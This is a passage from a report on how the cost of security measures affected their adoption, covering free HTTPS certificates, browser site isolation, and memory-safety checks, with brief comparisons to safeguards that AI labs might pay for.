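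By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built in support for Let's Encrypt. About half of all domains with its certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that many hosts offer their customers. Aas and colleagues attribute only 34% of the names in Let's Encrypt certificates to the largest providers that automatically gave every customer a certificate. Customers of cloud companies such as Amazon had to choose Let's Encrypt themselves.

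By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in circulation than all other certificate authorities combined. Yet its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The ten most popular sites all used certificates that traced back to two other authorities, DigiCert and GlobalSign. Free certificates therefore contributed much more to the rise in the number of encrypted sites than to the rise in encrypted browsing.

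### Pressure from browsers, search and government

In 2013, leaked documents revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Aertsen and colleagues describe an industry-wide "encryption rush" in response, in which Google, for example, encrypted the links between its data centres. The leaks gave large companies a reputational reason to adopt HTTPS, regardless of cost. Both teams that founded Let's Encrypt were already at work in 2012, so the leaks did not prompt its creation, but they may have helped it find donors.

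In August 2014, Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results. It called this a "very lightweight signal", but a shop that depended on search traffic might well have adopted HTTPS for even a small improvement in rank.

Browser makers also reserved some features for HTTPS sites. In April 2016, Chrome stopped letting HTTP pages ask for a user's location. Sites also needed HTTPS to use service workers, which let a page work offline. HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol released in 2015, does not require encryption, but the major browsers support it only on encrypted connections. Moving to HTTPS could therefore make a site faster, despite the old worry that encryption would slow it down.

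Browser warnings followed in early 2017, when Chrome and Firefox started to alert people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. Chrome began marking all HTTP sites as "Not Secure" in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). These warnings work like a penalty for sites without HTTPS, because they can drive visitors away.

The only legal requirement among these pressures was a 2015 order from the White House budget office that US federal agencies use HTTPS on their public websites. It did not apply to anyone else, so it can explain very little of the growth among shops, blogs and newspapers. One could measure its effect on federal sites by comparing them with state government sites, which could get the same free certificates but were under no federal order to use HTTPS.

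Mozilla helped create both the free certificates and the browser warnings. The fall in cost is hard to treat as a separate cause of HTTPS adoption, because the same people wanted an encrypted web and worked on both at once.

### How well the timing fits

The move to HTTPS began before free certificates became widely available in December 2015. HTTPS use in Chrome was already rising in July 2014, the first month of the data that Felt and colleagues used. An earlier study found that the number of top-million sites with certificates grew by 23% between 2012 and 2013.

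Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that were in Alexa's top million on each of five dates. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Date | No HTTPS | Let's Encrypt | Another authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2015 | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| January 2016 | 40% | 0.2% | 60% |
| February 2017 | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| January 2018 | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| January 2019 | 14% | 21% | 64% |

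By January 2016, the share of these sites without HTTPS had already fallen by four percentage points, when only 330 of them used Let's Encrypt. The share fell fastest between February 2017 and January 2018, just after browsers began to warn people about entering passwords on HTTP pages. It dropped by 13 points in those 11 months, compared with about 5 in the previous 13 months, although free certificates were available throughout both periods.

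Over the whole period, the share of sites without HTTPS fell by about 30 points. Even if every site using Let's Encrypt in 2019 had switched directly from HTTP, those sites would account for only 21 of those points. Some of the other certificates may also have been inexpensive because they came bundled with hosting.

The warnings plausibly explain the jump in 2017, but the dates are too far apart to be sure. Popular and long-lived sites are also the most able to pay, so a price cut should matter least to them. Free certificates probably mattered most to the small sites that Aertsen and colleagues studied, and particularly to the hosts that ran them.

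In 2017, Felt and colleagues predicted that widespread HTTPS adoption among small sites would take another five years unless a tool, a hosting service or an outreach campaign produced a breakthrough. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a 2025 Mozilla study by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, reports that the share of page loads over HTTPS in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019. It lists free certificates, search rankings and HTTPS-only features as likely causes but does not try to separate their effects.

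### Same price, different countries

Let's Encrypt certificates were free almost everywhere, but in 2017 people in East Asia used HTTPS much less than people elsewhere. The next table compares five countries. The first column of figures gives the share of each country's 100 most popular sites that offered HTTPS in 2017, and the other columns show how much Firefox browsing used HTTPS.

| Country | Top sites offering HTTPS, 2017 | HTTPS use, 2017 | HTTPS use, 2025 |
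|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 57% | 37% | 93.8% |
| South Korea | 75% | 33% | 91.2% |
| France | 67% | 61% | 96.8% |
| India | 68% | 65% | 83.2% |
| United States | 81% | 67% | 96.4% |

The 2017 usage figures from Felt and colleagues are for the median user, while the 2025 figures from Kerschbaumer and colleagues cover all page loads, so small differences between the two years mean little.

A free certificate was clearly not enough to get a country's browsing encrypted, but the lag is weaker evidence about price than it first seems. South Korea's popular sites were more likely to offer HTTPS than France's, yet South Koreans used it about half as much as the French did. Felt and colleagues suggest that people spend most of their time on the first few sites in the ranking, so a handful of portals can determine a country's figure. Companies that large could easily have paid for a certificate before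 2015, so their delay suggests that something other than price held them back. It does not show that small Japanese or Korean sites ignored the free offer.

Felt and colleagues did not know what was holding back HTTPS in East Asia. They suggested weaker public concern for privacy, old technology on popular sites, and laws on cryptography as possible causes. Old technology would count as a cost, since a site that has to rebuild its systems pays for that even if the certificate is free. In that case, the full cost of HTTPS would not have fallen very far in East Asia. If the reason was weak demand, the region would be better evidence against the claim about cost.

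By 2025, Japan and South Korea had nearly caught up, although the price of a Let's Encrypt certificate had not changed. Possible reasons include increased browser pressure and old systems coming up for replacement. India fell from near the top of the 2017 table to the bottom in 2025. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found an average of 72.2% across ten of the world's least developed countries, with only 51.2% in Sudan. Poverty doesn't fully explain the pattern, however, since Burkina Faso, one of the ten, reached 94.9%.

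### From a warning label to a default

HTTPS use in Chrome has hardly grown since about 2020, and Google has responded with more pressure. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before opening a public site over HTTP. The old "Not Secure" label was easy to miss and appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection.

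Chrome could not have asked permission before opening insecure sites in 2015 without interrupting people constantly. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that when much of the web still used HTTP, labelling insecure sites was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience. In 2026, nearly 95% of desktop users see no permission prompts in a given week, according to a Google figure quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Chrome also remembers a user's permission for a site until they have gone at least two weeks without visiting it.

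Cheap certificates raised the number of encrypted sites, which made it easier for browser makers to put pressure on the rest. The later growth that followed from this pressure was therefore partly an indirect effect of cheap certificates.

Firefox has an optional mode that asks before opening any site without HTTPS, but only about two million people ever enabled it, and about a third of them later turned it off. For most users, Mozilla has preferred to have Firefox try HTTPS first and fall back to HTTP without asking if that fails.

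### Rules that assume automation

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 authorities that took part voted in favor and five abstained. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, because a thief can use it only until the certificate expires.

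An owner who renews a certificate by hand once a year will have to do so about eight times a year under the new limit. At an hour per renewal, each certificate will take a full working day a year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's support page *SSL/TLS Certificate* strongly recommends ACME to anyone still renewing by hand.

Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives a reason such a limit would have been harder to impose a decade earlier. In 2015, few tools for automatic renewal existed, and Let's Encrypt cared more about making HTTPS available to everyone than about getting them to automate renewal. The tools have since matured, and Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028.

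The new rule could still push some sites away from HTTPS. TWCA of Taiwan, one of the authorities that abstained, warned that sites that fail to automate might go back to HTTP, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. AppViewX sells certificate management software, so it has an interest in the warning, but the risk is real for an owner whose equipment cannot run an ACME program. Chrome's new prompt makes going back less attractive.

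Browser makers can also act without a vote. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. The change is part of a faster move to cryptography that quantum computers could not break. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key have 102 days to replace them, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. A site that renews 90-day certificates automatically may get its replacement through normal renewal if its authority switches keys soon enough. Owners who renew by hand will have to notice the announcement and act on it.

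### What is still unencrypted

Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 2.4% of page loads in Firefox in early 2025 went to ordinary websites over plain HTTP, and another 5.5% went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router.

For some of the public sites still on HTTP, cost is not a significant obstacle. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic in Chrome, and Thompson and colleagues write that for many of them the move "isn't disproportionately hard, but simply has not received attention". Many used HTTP only for an instant redirect, invisible to visitors, to an HTTPS page. Others had a technical reason. A manufacturer's website, for example, could not easily configure a device in a customer's home over HTTPS, because the device had no certificate and browsers block encrypted pages from loading unencrypted content. Chrome now lets such a page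 reach the device if the user gives permission.

Local addresses are the largest source of HTTP traffic in Chrome, and trusted certificates for them are still hard to get. Thousands of home networks use the address 192.168.0.1 for their router, so there is no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. On Linux, which many developers use, HTTPS accounts for 84% of all Chrome page loads but nearly 97% of page loads from public sites.

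Almost all browsing of public sites, where certificates are free and easy to get, uses HTTPS, while most browsing of local addresses, where getting a certificate is complicated, does not. This is probably the clearest evidence in the record that price and difficulty affect adoption. But other differences may explain part of the gap. An attacker has to be on the same network to tamper with local traffic, so encrypting it has less benefit, and Chrome's default warnings do not apply to local addresses.

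## Browser sandboxing: a costly protection switched on for everyone

Unlike HTTPS certificates, browser sandboxing never became free, and a handful of browser makers turned it on for all their users. In 2018, Google turned on the most thorough form of sandboxing for almost all desktop Chrome users, which raised the browser's memory use by about a tenth.

### How a browser keeps websites apart

A browser runs code written by strangers. Early browsers ran all of it in a single process, the unit an operating system uses to keep one program's memory separate from another's. A bug in the browser could therefore let a web page install malware on the computer. From about 2008, Chrome and other browsers split the work between two kinds of process. A privileged browser process can save files and look up stored passwords. Renderer processes, which turn a page's code into what the user sees, run in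 a sandbox and must go through the browser process to reach anything outside it.

This split protected the computer from websites, but it did less to protect websites from each other. Two sites could share a renderer process, and an embedded frame from another site, such as an advert or a video, usually ran in the same process as the page around it. An attacker who took control of a shared process could read everything in it, including another site's data.

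Google's Site Isolation locks each Chrome renderer process to one site. If a news page contains an advertiser's frame, the frame runs in a different process, and Chrome combines the two on the screen. Chrome also keeps sensitive files out of other sites' processes. Without this filter, a hostile page could request a bank statement as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the statement would be in the memory of that page's process. The browser process also checks which site each renderer belongs to before handing over cookies or passwords, so an attacker who controls a renderer cannot get another site's data by forging a request.

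### Five years of engineering

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that Google's work to build and deploy the system took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Moving frames to other processes was the most disruptive part. Rendering engines predated multi-process browsers and had been designed to handle a whole page in one process, so engineers had to rework ordinary features such as printing and searching within a page. In *What's Up With Site Isolation* (2023), an interview published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Reis adds that the team could hardly begin until Google stopped sharing its rendering engine with Safari and other browsers.

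The team also had to avoid breaking existing websites. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets subdomains of the same site, such as foo.example.com and bar.example.com, access each other's pages. Chrome therefore does not separate subdomains of the same site, so Site Isolation does not protect them from each other. Many websites also label their files wrongly. If Chrome's filter had relied on the labels alone, it would have blocked 20% of responses, including scripts that pages needed. Chrome also checks the beginning of each file, so it blocks less than 1% of responses. Images and videos from other sites still enter the page's process, because excluding them would have been too complex.

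After launch, the team received about 20 reports of bugs in the new system, none bad enough to make it turn Site Isolation off.

### What it costs in memory and speed

Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows for two weeks in October 2018, one with Site Isolation and one without. The table gives the browser's total memory use in each group, from light users to the heaviest.

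| Percentile of users' memory use | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 353 MB | 398 MB | 13% |
| 50th | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| 75th | 1,118 MB | 1,241 MB | 11% |
| 95th | 2,857 MB | 3,131 MB | 10% |
| 99th | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 9% |

The number of renderer processes rose by 40–50%, much more than total memory use did, but each process had less to do. The median renderer's memory fell from 87 MB to 42 MB.

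Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Going back or forward to a recent page slowed more, by 28% at the 25th percentile (from 177 to 227 milliseconds), because Chrome often loads such pages from storage and so can't start a new process while waiting for the network.

Chrome reduces the overhead by putting frames from the same site into one process, even when they are in different tabs, and by keeping a spare process ready for the next page. Without the spare, the 2.25% delay would have been 5.1%. The results also depended heavily on how the team measured them. When Reis and colleagues opened single pages with nothing else running, memory use rose by as much as 89%, on a gaming site that needed ten processes. Real users have several tabs open, and those tabs share processes, which reduces the extra memory needed. A team that had only the single-page tests might well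 have decided that Site Isolation used too much memory.

Security engineers have a rule of thumb that protections with more than about 10% overhead are rarely widely adopted. Site Isolation's memory overhead is close to that limit, while its effect on page load time is well below it.

### Spectre raised the benefit

Spectre, a design flaw in most modern processors, became public in January 2018 along with a related flaw, Meltdown. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and keeps working before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can work out what the processor accessed by timing how long it takes to read certain data. Code on a web page can do this, so a hostile page could read any memory in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs.

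The Chrome team started work on Site Isolation to limit the damage when attackers found bugs in the renderer. Reis (2018) writes in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that the team had pursued the idea for years "independently of Spectre". According to the Chromium interview, the team was working on first steps towards isolating some websites when it learned of Spectre. It then spent about six months getting everything else to work. Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for 99% of desktop users in mid-2018, which increased memory use by about 10–13%. Google temporarily left the other 1% without it to monitor performance. Chrome 77 added protection against a fully hijacked renderer, the original goal, in 2019.

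Memory overhead did not fall much before the launch. Google had offered companies an optional version in Chrome 63, in December 2017, and 9to5Google reported the company's estimate that it would use 10–20% more memory. The later figure of 10–13% may reflect real savings or just better measurement. The private benefit, B in the adoption formula, clearly did change. Reis and colleagues are unusually plain about how much overhead the company would accept for a safety measure. They write that, given the severity of the attacks and the weakness of the alternatives, the Chrome team "was willing to accept 9-13% memory overhead".

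Those alternatives had drawbacks too. Browser makers had made their clocks less precise and disabled a feature that some web applications, including AutoCAD, relied on, but attackers could build other clocks. Changes to how browsers compile JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, slowed some workloads by up to 15% and still did not block some forms of the attack. Once Site Isolation was on, Chrome could restore the precise clocks and drop the compiler changes. The recovered speed partly offset the extra memory use, so the net burden of Site Isolation after Spectre was smaller than its overhead suggests. Site Isolation does not stop attacks that read the memory of another process or of the operating system, which need separate fixes in hardware and the operating system.

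Spectre is good evidence that a safety measure can spread when its benefit jumps, even if its running cost stays substantial. It is weaker evidence that cost did not matter, because by January 2018 Google had already done most of the engineering and had only to weigh the remaining work and the extra memory. Nobody could have built the system from nothing in six months, however alarming the flaw. It is also unclear what Google would have done without Spectre. It might have isolated only the most sensitive sites, as it later did on phones.

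### Firefox, three years later

Mozilla faced the same flaw at the same time but had more work left to do before it could launch isolation. In July 2018, the month Google announced its launch, Maglione (2018) explained the problem to Firefox's developers in *Fission MemShrink Newsletter #1*. Mozilla expected isolation to require at least 100 processes in an average session. To keep the extra memory below 1 GB, each process could use no more than 10 MB before it loaded a page. At the time, each used 17–21 MB on Windows and 25–35 MB on Mac and Linux, so 100 processes would use up to 3.5 GB.

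Mozilla's figure of 100 was cautious, since Chrome users at the 99th percentile had about 53 renderer processes. The target was also somewhat flexible. When another developer asked whether missing it would prevent a release, Maglione replied that an overhead of 1.1 GB might not, but that it would make users unhappy. He also warned that failure would leave Firefox as the only major browser without site isolation. Chrome's launch had therefore given Mozilla a reputational reason to follow, as well as a security one.

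Developers cut Firefox's memory use a few kilobytes at a time. Mozilla's *Project Fission/Memory* records that an empty process shrank from 21.5 MB in the second quarter of 2018 to 15.1 MB in the third quarter of 2019 on Windows, and from 34.3 MB to 19.5 MB on Linux. That was still well above the target. *Doubling the Number of Content Processes in Firefox* explains that the memory saved early on allowed a partial improvement, with Firefox spreading websites over eight shared processes instead of four from version 66. Two unrelated sites could still share a process. When Mozilla published *Introducing Firefox's new Site Isolation Security Architecture* in 2021, it was still testing full isolation with some users of its preview versions. It began the general rollout later that year, promising to extend full isolation to Firefox 94 users over several weeks.

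Spectre gave Google and Mozilla a reason to act, but Google was ready in about six months and Mozilla took more than three years. The difference fits this report's claim about costs, because Google had already done most of the engineering and Firefox used more memory per process. Mozilla is also much smaller, which would have slowed it down anyway.

### Phones get less protection

Chrome on Android is a cleaner comparison, because the same company faced the same flaw with much of the same code. Phones have less memory, and Android often shuts down background pages, leaving fewer processes for new frames to share.

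In 2019, Google introduced a smaller version for Android phones that isolated only sites where the user had typed a password, plus a list of sites where mobile users often entered one. The feature required at least 2 GB of memory and increased memory use by about 3–5% (Chromium Blog, *Recent Site Isolation improvements*, 2019). Google (2021) extended the protection to sites where people sign in through another company's account and to sites that request it, but wrote that isolating every site was still "too costly for most Android devices".

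Six years after site isolation first came to Android, Chrome on phones still isolated a site by default only if the user logged in or submitted a form there, according to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* (2025). Users who turn on Advanced Protection, a setting for people at high risk such as journalists, get full isolation if their phone has at least 4 GB of memory. Google says memory is the reason Chrome isolates fewer sites on phones than on desktop computers.

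Chrome on Android therefore keeps its average overhead low by using a resource-intensive safeguard only on the sites where it matters most. Finding those sites takes little work because the browser can detect when someone enters a password. This method misses sites that show private information without a login, such as an internal company page.

Firefox has been even slower to adopt isolation on phones. Its Android version moved to the new architecture with version 147 in January 2026, but Mozilla (2026) said in a September forum thread that isolation remained off in the ordinary release. Users could join a trial that isolated "high value" sites. One who did complained that the browser had become much slower and used more battery. Mozilla says it still intends to make isolation the default.

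In 2023, Google could not turn on site isolation in Chrome for iPhones, because Chrome there had to use Apple's rendering engine, which did not support it. A company that controls a platform can block a protection that another company has already paid to develop.

### One company decides and its users pay

Google wrote the software for site isolation, which uses an extra 75 MB of memory on the median Chrome user's computer. Hardly any users chose it. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* page, it is now on for all desktop users, and turning it off requires finding an experimental setting whose "Disabled" option is labeled "not recommended".

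C in the adoption formula therefore includes the browser maker's own engineering and any users it loses to a faster rival, but not the full value of the memory sandboxing takes up on users' computers. Externalities usually lead companies to spend too little on safety, but here users also bear part of the burden, which makes companies more willing to adopt the protection.

Competition limits how much speed and memory a browser maker can give up for security, because users can switch from a slow browser even if they don't know why it is slow. In the replies to Maglione, the Mozilla engineer Randell Jesup noted that the more memory Firefox used, the worse it would look compared with Chrome.

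AI labs can also set defaults for millions of people, but they usually pay for the computing themselves. A lab that checks every answer with a second model bears the expense unless it raises its prices. Google's willingness to impose a 10% memory overhead on its users is therefore weak evidence of how much extra compute a lab would buy. It is better evidence of whether a lab would accept burdens that fall on users, such as slower answers.

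### Later sandboxes inside the process

Each new process uses a fixed amount of memory, so browser makers have also looked for ways to confine risky code within an existing process.

RLBox confines individual third-party software libraries. Firefox 95 brought it to all desktop and mobile versions of the browser in December 2021. Mozilla compiles a library into WebAssembly, a format that limits the memory a program can reach, then converts that into ordinary machine code. The limits survive the conversion, so a bug in the library is much harder to exploit. MacRumors' *Firefox 95 Brings Security, Performance, and Efficiency Improvements to Mac* (2021) lists five isolated modules, including Firefox's spell checker and a component that reads web fonts. Phones got RLBox at the same time as desktop computers, but they still lacked site isolation almost five years later.

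Google took a similar approach with V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The V8 Sandbox restricts the engine's code to part of the process's memory, so an attacker who corrupts that part should not be able to reach the rest. TechRadar's *Google Chrome has a new tool to help protect against memory corruption* reports that the sandbox adds an overhead of about 1% or less on two standard speed tests, low enough for Google to enable it by default on Android and desktop systems.

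The V8 sandbox adds little overhead, but it was slow to build. The V8 team had worked on it for almost three years when Chrome 123 came out in 2024, and called that version a sort of "beta" release because problems remained before the sandbox could be a strong barrier. Google was still rolling it out in 2025. Bugs can also delay turning a sandbox on by default. In December 2025, *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) undid a change that had turned on a sandbox for Chrome's network process, citing a bug report.

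Turning off V8's optimising compilers, which make JavaScript run faster, would have blocked about half of the V8 bugs that attackers are known to have exploited, but it noticeably slows some websites. Google leaves the compilers on for ordinary users and turns them off under Advanced Protection, which is mainly for people who expect to be attacked. Anyone can change the setting. By contrast, Google turns on the sandbox, which has a 1% overhead, for everyone.

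## Memory safety: run-time checks and safer languages

Attackers often hijack a browser or other program through a memory error, in which the program reads or writes memory it should not access. Of the many defences against these errors, some slow a program by less than 1% and others more than double its running time. Which ones firms have adopted gives some idea of how much slowdown they will accept.

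### Two memory errors and two remedies

Browsers and operating systems consist largely of code in C and C++, languages that leave programmers to keep track of memory themselves. Two lines of C are enough for a mistake:

```
int prices[3] = {5, 8, 12};
prices[7] = input;
```

The first line reserves space for three numbers, in positions 0 to 2. The next line stores a number from the user in position 7. C does not check whether a position is in range, so the program overwrites whatever is there. This is an out-of-bounds error. If the program stores whether the user is an administrator there, an attacker can become one by typing the right number.

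A use-after-free error involves memory that the program has already given up:

```
char *note = malloc(16);
free(note);
strcpy(note, input);
```

Here the program reserves 16 bytes, releases them, and then copies the user's text into them anyway. By then, another part of the program may be using the same bytes, perhaps to store the location of the next instructions to run. An attacker who controls the text could then take over the program.

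Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that out-of-bounds and closely related errors made up 40% of the memory errors that attackers were caught exploiting between 2014 and 2023.

One remedy is to add checks to existing C and C++ code. For example, before writing to position 7 of a list, the program checks that the list is long enough and stops if it isn't. Use-after-free errors are harder to check for, because the program has to know whether the memory behind each pointer (a stored memory address) is still in use. Each check adds to the program's running time.

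The other remedy is to write the program in a language that prevents these errors. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, gives each piece of memory a single owner. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, rejects code that could use memory after the owner has released it. This check happens before the program runs, so it doesn't slow the program down. Rust still checks bounds at run time, except where the compiler can prove that a check is unnecessary. Programmers can bypass some of the rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

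Added checks mostly make programs slower, while Rust mostly requires more engineering work, since programmers have to learn the language and write or rewrite code in it.

### The 10% rule

In their 2013 paper *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed 30 years of defences against memory errors and asked why firms used so few of them. They concluded that defences with more than roughly 10% overhead rarely gain wide adoption. Some people in the industry wanted less than 5%, a limit that also appeared in the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences.

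The table shows some of the defences they compared. The overheads are the extra running time on standard test programs.

| Defence | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In wide use by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking data as non-executable | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing (WIT) | 10% | 25% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No |
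| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No |

Stack cookies are secret values that a program places in memory next to an important address. If an overflow changes the address, it usually changes the cookie too, which the program can detect. This adds little overhead, but it protects only one kind of target. SoftBound records the lowest and highest valid address for every pointer and checks them each time the program uses the pointer. If it covers the whole program, it catches every out-of-bounds error. CETS adds the same protection against use-after-free errors. A program that uses both takes more than twice as long to run.

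Adoption required more than low overhead. Szekeres and colleagues write that a defence must not cause false alarms, because a firm cannot accept crashes during normal operation. It must also work without changes to the source code. Most of the industry experts they refer to considered even small manual changes impractical. A defence should also work alongside unprotected libraries, since few firms can rebuild all the software they depend on.

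The evidence for the 10% figure is weak. Every defence in wide use had an average overhead of about 0%, and the lowest overhead among those that firms had not adopted was 5%. A limit of 1% would fit these cases as well as a limit of 10%. The overheads came from the developers of each tool, who measured them on different machines and sometimes different programs.

Most of the defences that firms passed over also had drawbacks besides slowing programs down. WIT's overhead was within the 10% limit, and Szekeres and colleagues blame compatibility problems for its failure. SoftBound was only four years old, so it had had little time to spread. The researchers could not tell whether firms would have adopted a tool with 8% overhead and no other drawbacks, because nobody had built one.

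The survey's best evidence concerns address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory. On 32-bit Linux systems, randomising the shared libraries added almost no overhead, while randomising the main program as well slowed it by about 10% on average. Most versions of Linux randomised the libraries by default but not the main program. The technique and the people deciding were the same in both cases, so overhead is a much more convincing explanation for the choice here.

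The rule also applies only to software in everyday use. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, slows programs by 73%, and Valgrind's Memcheck makes them about ten times slower. Yet Szekeres and colleagues describe the two as perhaps the most widely used tools of their kind. Developers run them during testing, when a slow program uses extra machine time but doesn't affect customers.

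The rule also does not cover memory use, which Szekeres and colleagues consider much less of a problem than lost speed for most applications. So Site Isolation's 10–13% memory overhead is not a real exception.

### Google's bounds checks

C++ programmers usually take basic structures such as lists from the language's standard library, so a check inside the library protects every program that uses it. Google uses libc++, the version from LLVM, an open-source compiler project. Hardened libc++ is the same library with safety checks turned on. If a program tries to read the eighth item in a list of three, a check stops the program before it reads whatever else is in memory.

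LLVM offers several levels of hardening. Its "fast" mode includes only security-critical checks that take a small, fixed amount of time, and LLVM recommends it for most projects.

Google turned on the checks in Chrome in 2022 and then in the software on its servers, which runs services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. The server rollout had three stages:

1. Google first enabled the checks in its automated tests, more than a year before it announced the rollout in November 2024. They exposed hundreds of bugs that nobody had noticed, which engineers fixed.
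2. It then ran the hardened library in testing and pre-production systems. Developers had time to deal with new problems, and Google measured the effect on speed.
3. Over several months, it extended the checks to live services, starting with a small set and watching for crashes and slowdowns.

The stages were necessary because a program can contain a bug for years without harm. Once a check stops the program whenever the bug occurs, users see new crashes. To them, these are no better than false alarms, even though the bug is real.

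The average overhead across Google's services was 0.30%, down from 0.35% before engineers found and removed an unnecessary check. Google contributed this improvement to LLVM, so its adoption of the checks also reduced the overhead for other users of the library. After careful review, Google still skips the checks in a few pieces of code where speed matters most, and the checks were still off in a very small number of other components as of late 2024.

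The checks had uncovered more than 1,000 bugs by then, and Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30% as engineers fixed the bugs. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff were attacking its systems.

Even 0.30% is a lot of computing for a company as large as Google, which describes the commitment as substantial. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the checks would cost $30 million a year, or $20,000 per bug if they prevented 1,500 bugs. That could well be a bargain if a single serious breach costs millions, but a company would need to know both the cost per prevented bug and the cost of a breach to judge.

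Hardened libc++ meets Szekeres and colleagues' conditions much better than SoftBound does. Developers had to fix the bugs that the checks revealed, but they did not have to annotate or rewrite working code. Hardened libc++ also protects much less, because it does not catch most use-after-free errors or check code that accesses memory directly through a pointer instead of through the library. Google is moving its code towards a stricter style, called Safe Buffers, in which every access has a bounds check.

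### When engineers overestimate the cost

Google called the 0.30% overhead "surprisingly low". Chandler Carruth, a Google engineer who has long worked on C++ compilers, explained the surprise in a 2024 blog post, *Story-time*. He wrote that engineers had for years overestimated how much bounds checks slow programs down, which discouraged the work that would have made the checks faster. Compilers got better at handling the checks partly because safer languages needed the improvement.

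A good compiler can remove many checks. If a loop goes through a list from the first item to the last, the compiler can prove that the position is always valid and leave out the check. Few C++ programs had such checks, so compiler engineers had little reason to work on removing them. Rust checks bounds by default and also uses LLVM, so improvements made for Rust could help C++ as well.

Carruth's account matters for the adoption formula, B + P + R ≥ C, because the formula treats the cost C as known, while a firm decides based on what it thinks C is. A firm that would accept an overhead of 1% but believes the checks add 10% will not adopt them, even if they really add 0.3%. It may never discover the mistake, because the easiest way to measure the overhead is to turn the checks on. Publishing a good measurement could therefore increase adoption even if the real overhead stays the same. An AI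 lab that relies on the first published overhead of a safeguard could make the same mistake.

But the old estimates had some basis. Baggy Bounds Checking was among the fastest tools of its day and still added 60% to running time. It checked far more than hardened libc++ does, and its developers tested it on programs that keep the processor constantly busy. Szekeres and colleagues warn that overheads look much smaller on servers, which spend much of their time waiting for data. So better compilers explain only part of the difference between 60% and 0.3%, and it is hard to say how much.

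The improvement in compilers is still fairly good evidence for the claim about cost. Much of the demand for it came from outside C++, so C++ users got lower-cost checks without having to ask for them first. But Rust users also wanted memory safety, and interest in it was growing everywhere at the time. Google may have adopted the checks because of that interest as well as the lower cost.

### Memory tagging in Arm processors

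In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect new hardware features for memory safety. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, has since developed one called the Memory Tagging Extension. The processor gives each 16-byte piece of memory one of 16 tags, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it is supposed to reach. If a program follows a pointer to memory with a different tag, the processor reports an error. Tags are random, so a wrong pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. The extension catches out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors, and programs need no changes.

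*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this slows programs on real processors. The table gives the extra running time on a standard set of 12 programs. With immediate checking, the processor stops at the faulty instruction, while with delayed checking, it records the error and the operating system detects it a little later.

| Processor core | Checking | Average overhead | Worst program |
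|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | Immediate | 56% | 564% |
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | Delayed | 8% | 21% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | Immediate | 23% | 83% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | Delayed | 18% | 82% |
| Google Pixel 8, slowest core | Immediate | 14% | 32% |
| Google Pixel 8, slowest core | Delayed | 8% | 22% |
| AmpereOne server processor | Immediate | 10% | 43% |

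A newer set of programs ran an average of 3% slower on AmpereOne and 2% slower on Apple's M5, but one compiler workload ran 25% slower on AmpereOne and 29% slower on the M5.

The worst slowdown, 564%, came from a program that writes to memory in a tight loop. On the Pixel's fastest core, each write must wait for the processor to finish checking the previous write's tag. The same program slowed by only 1% on the middle core, so Noh and colleagues conclude that the problem is the fastest core's design, not memory tagging itself. They traced the 43% slowdown on AmpereOne to a different flaw, which its manufacturer, Ampere, confirmed and said it had fixed in its next processor.

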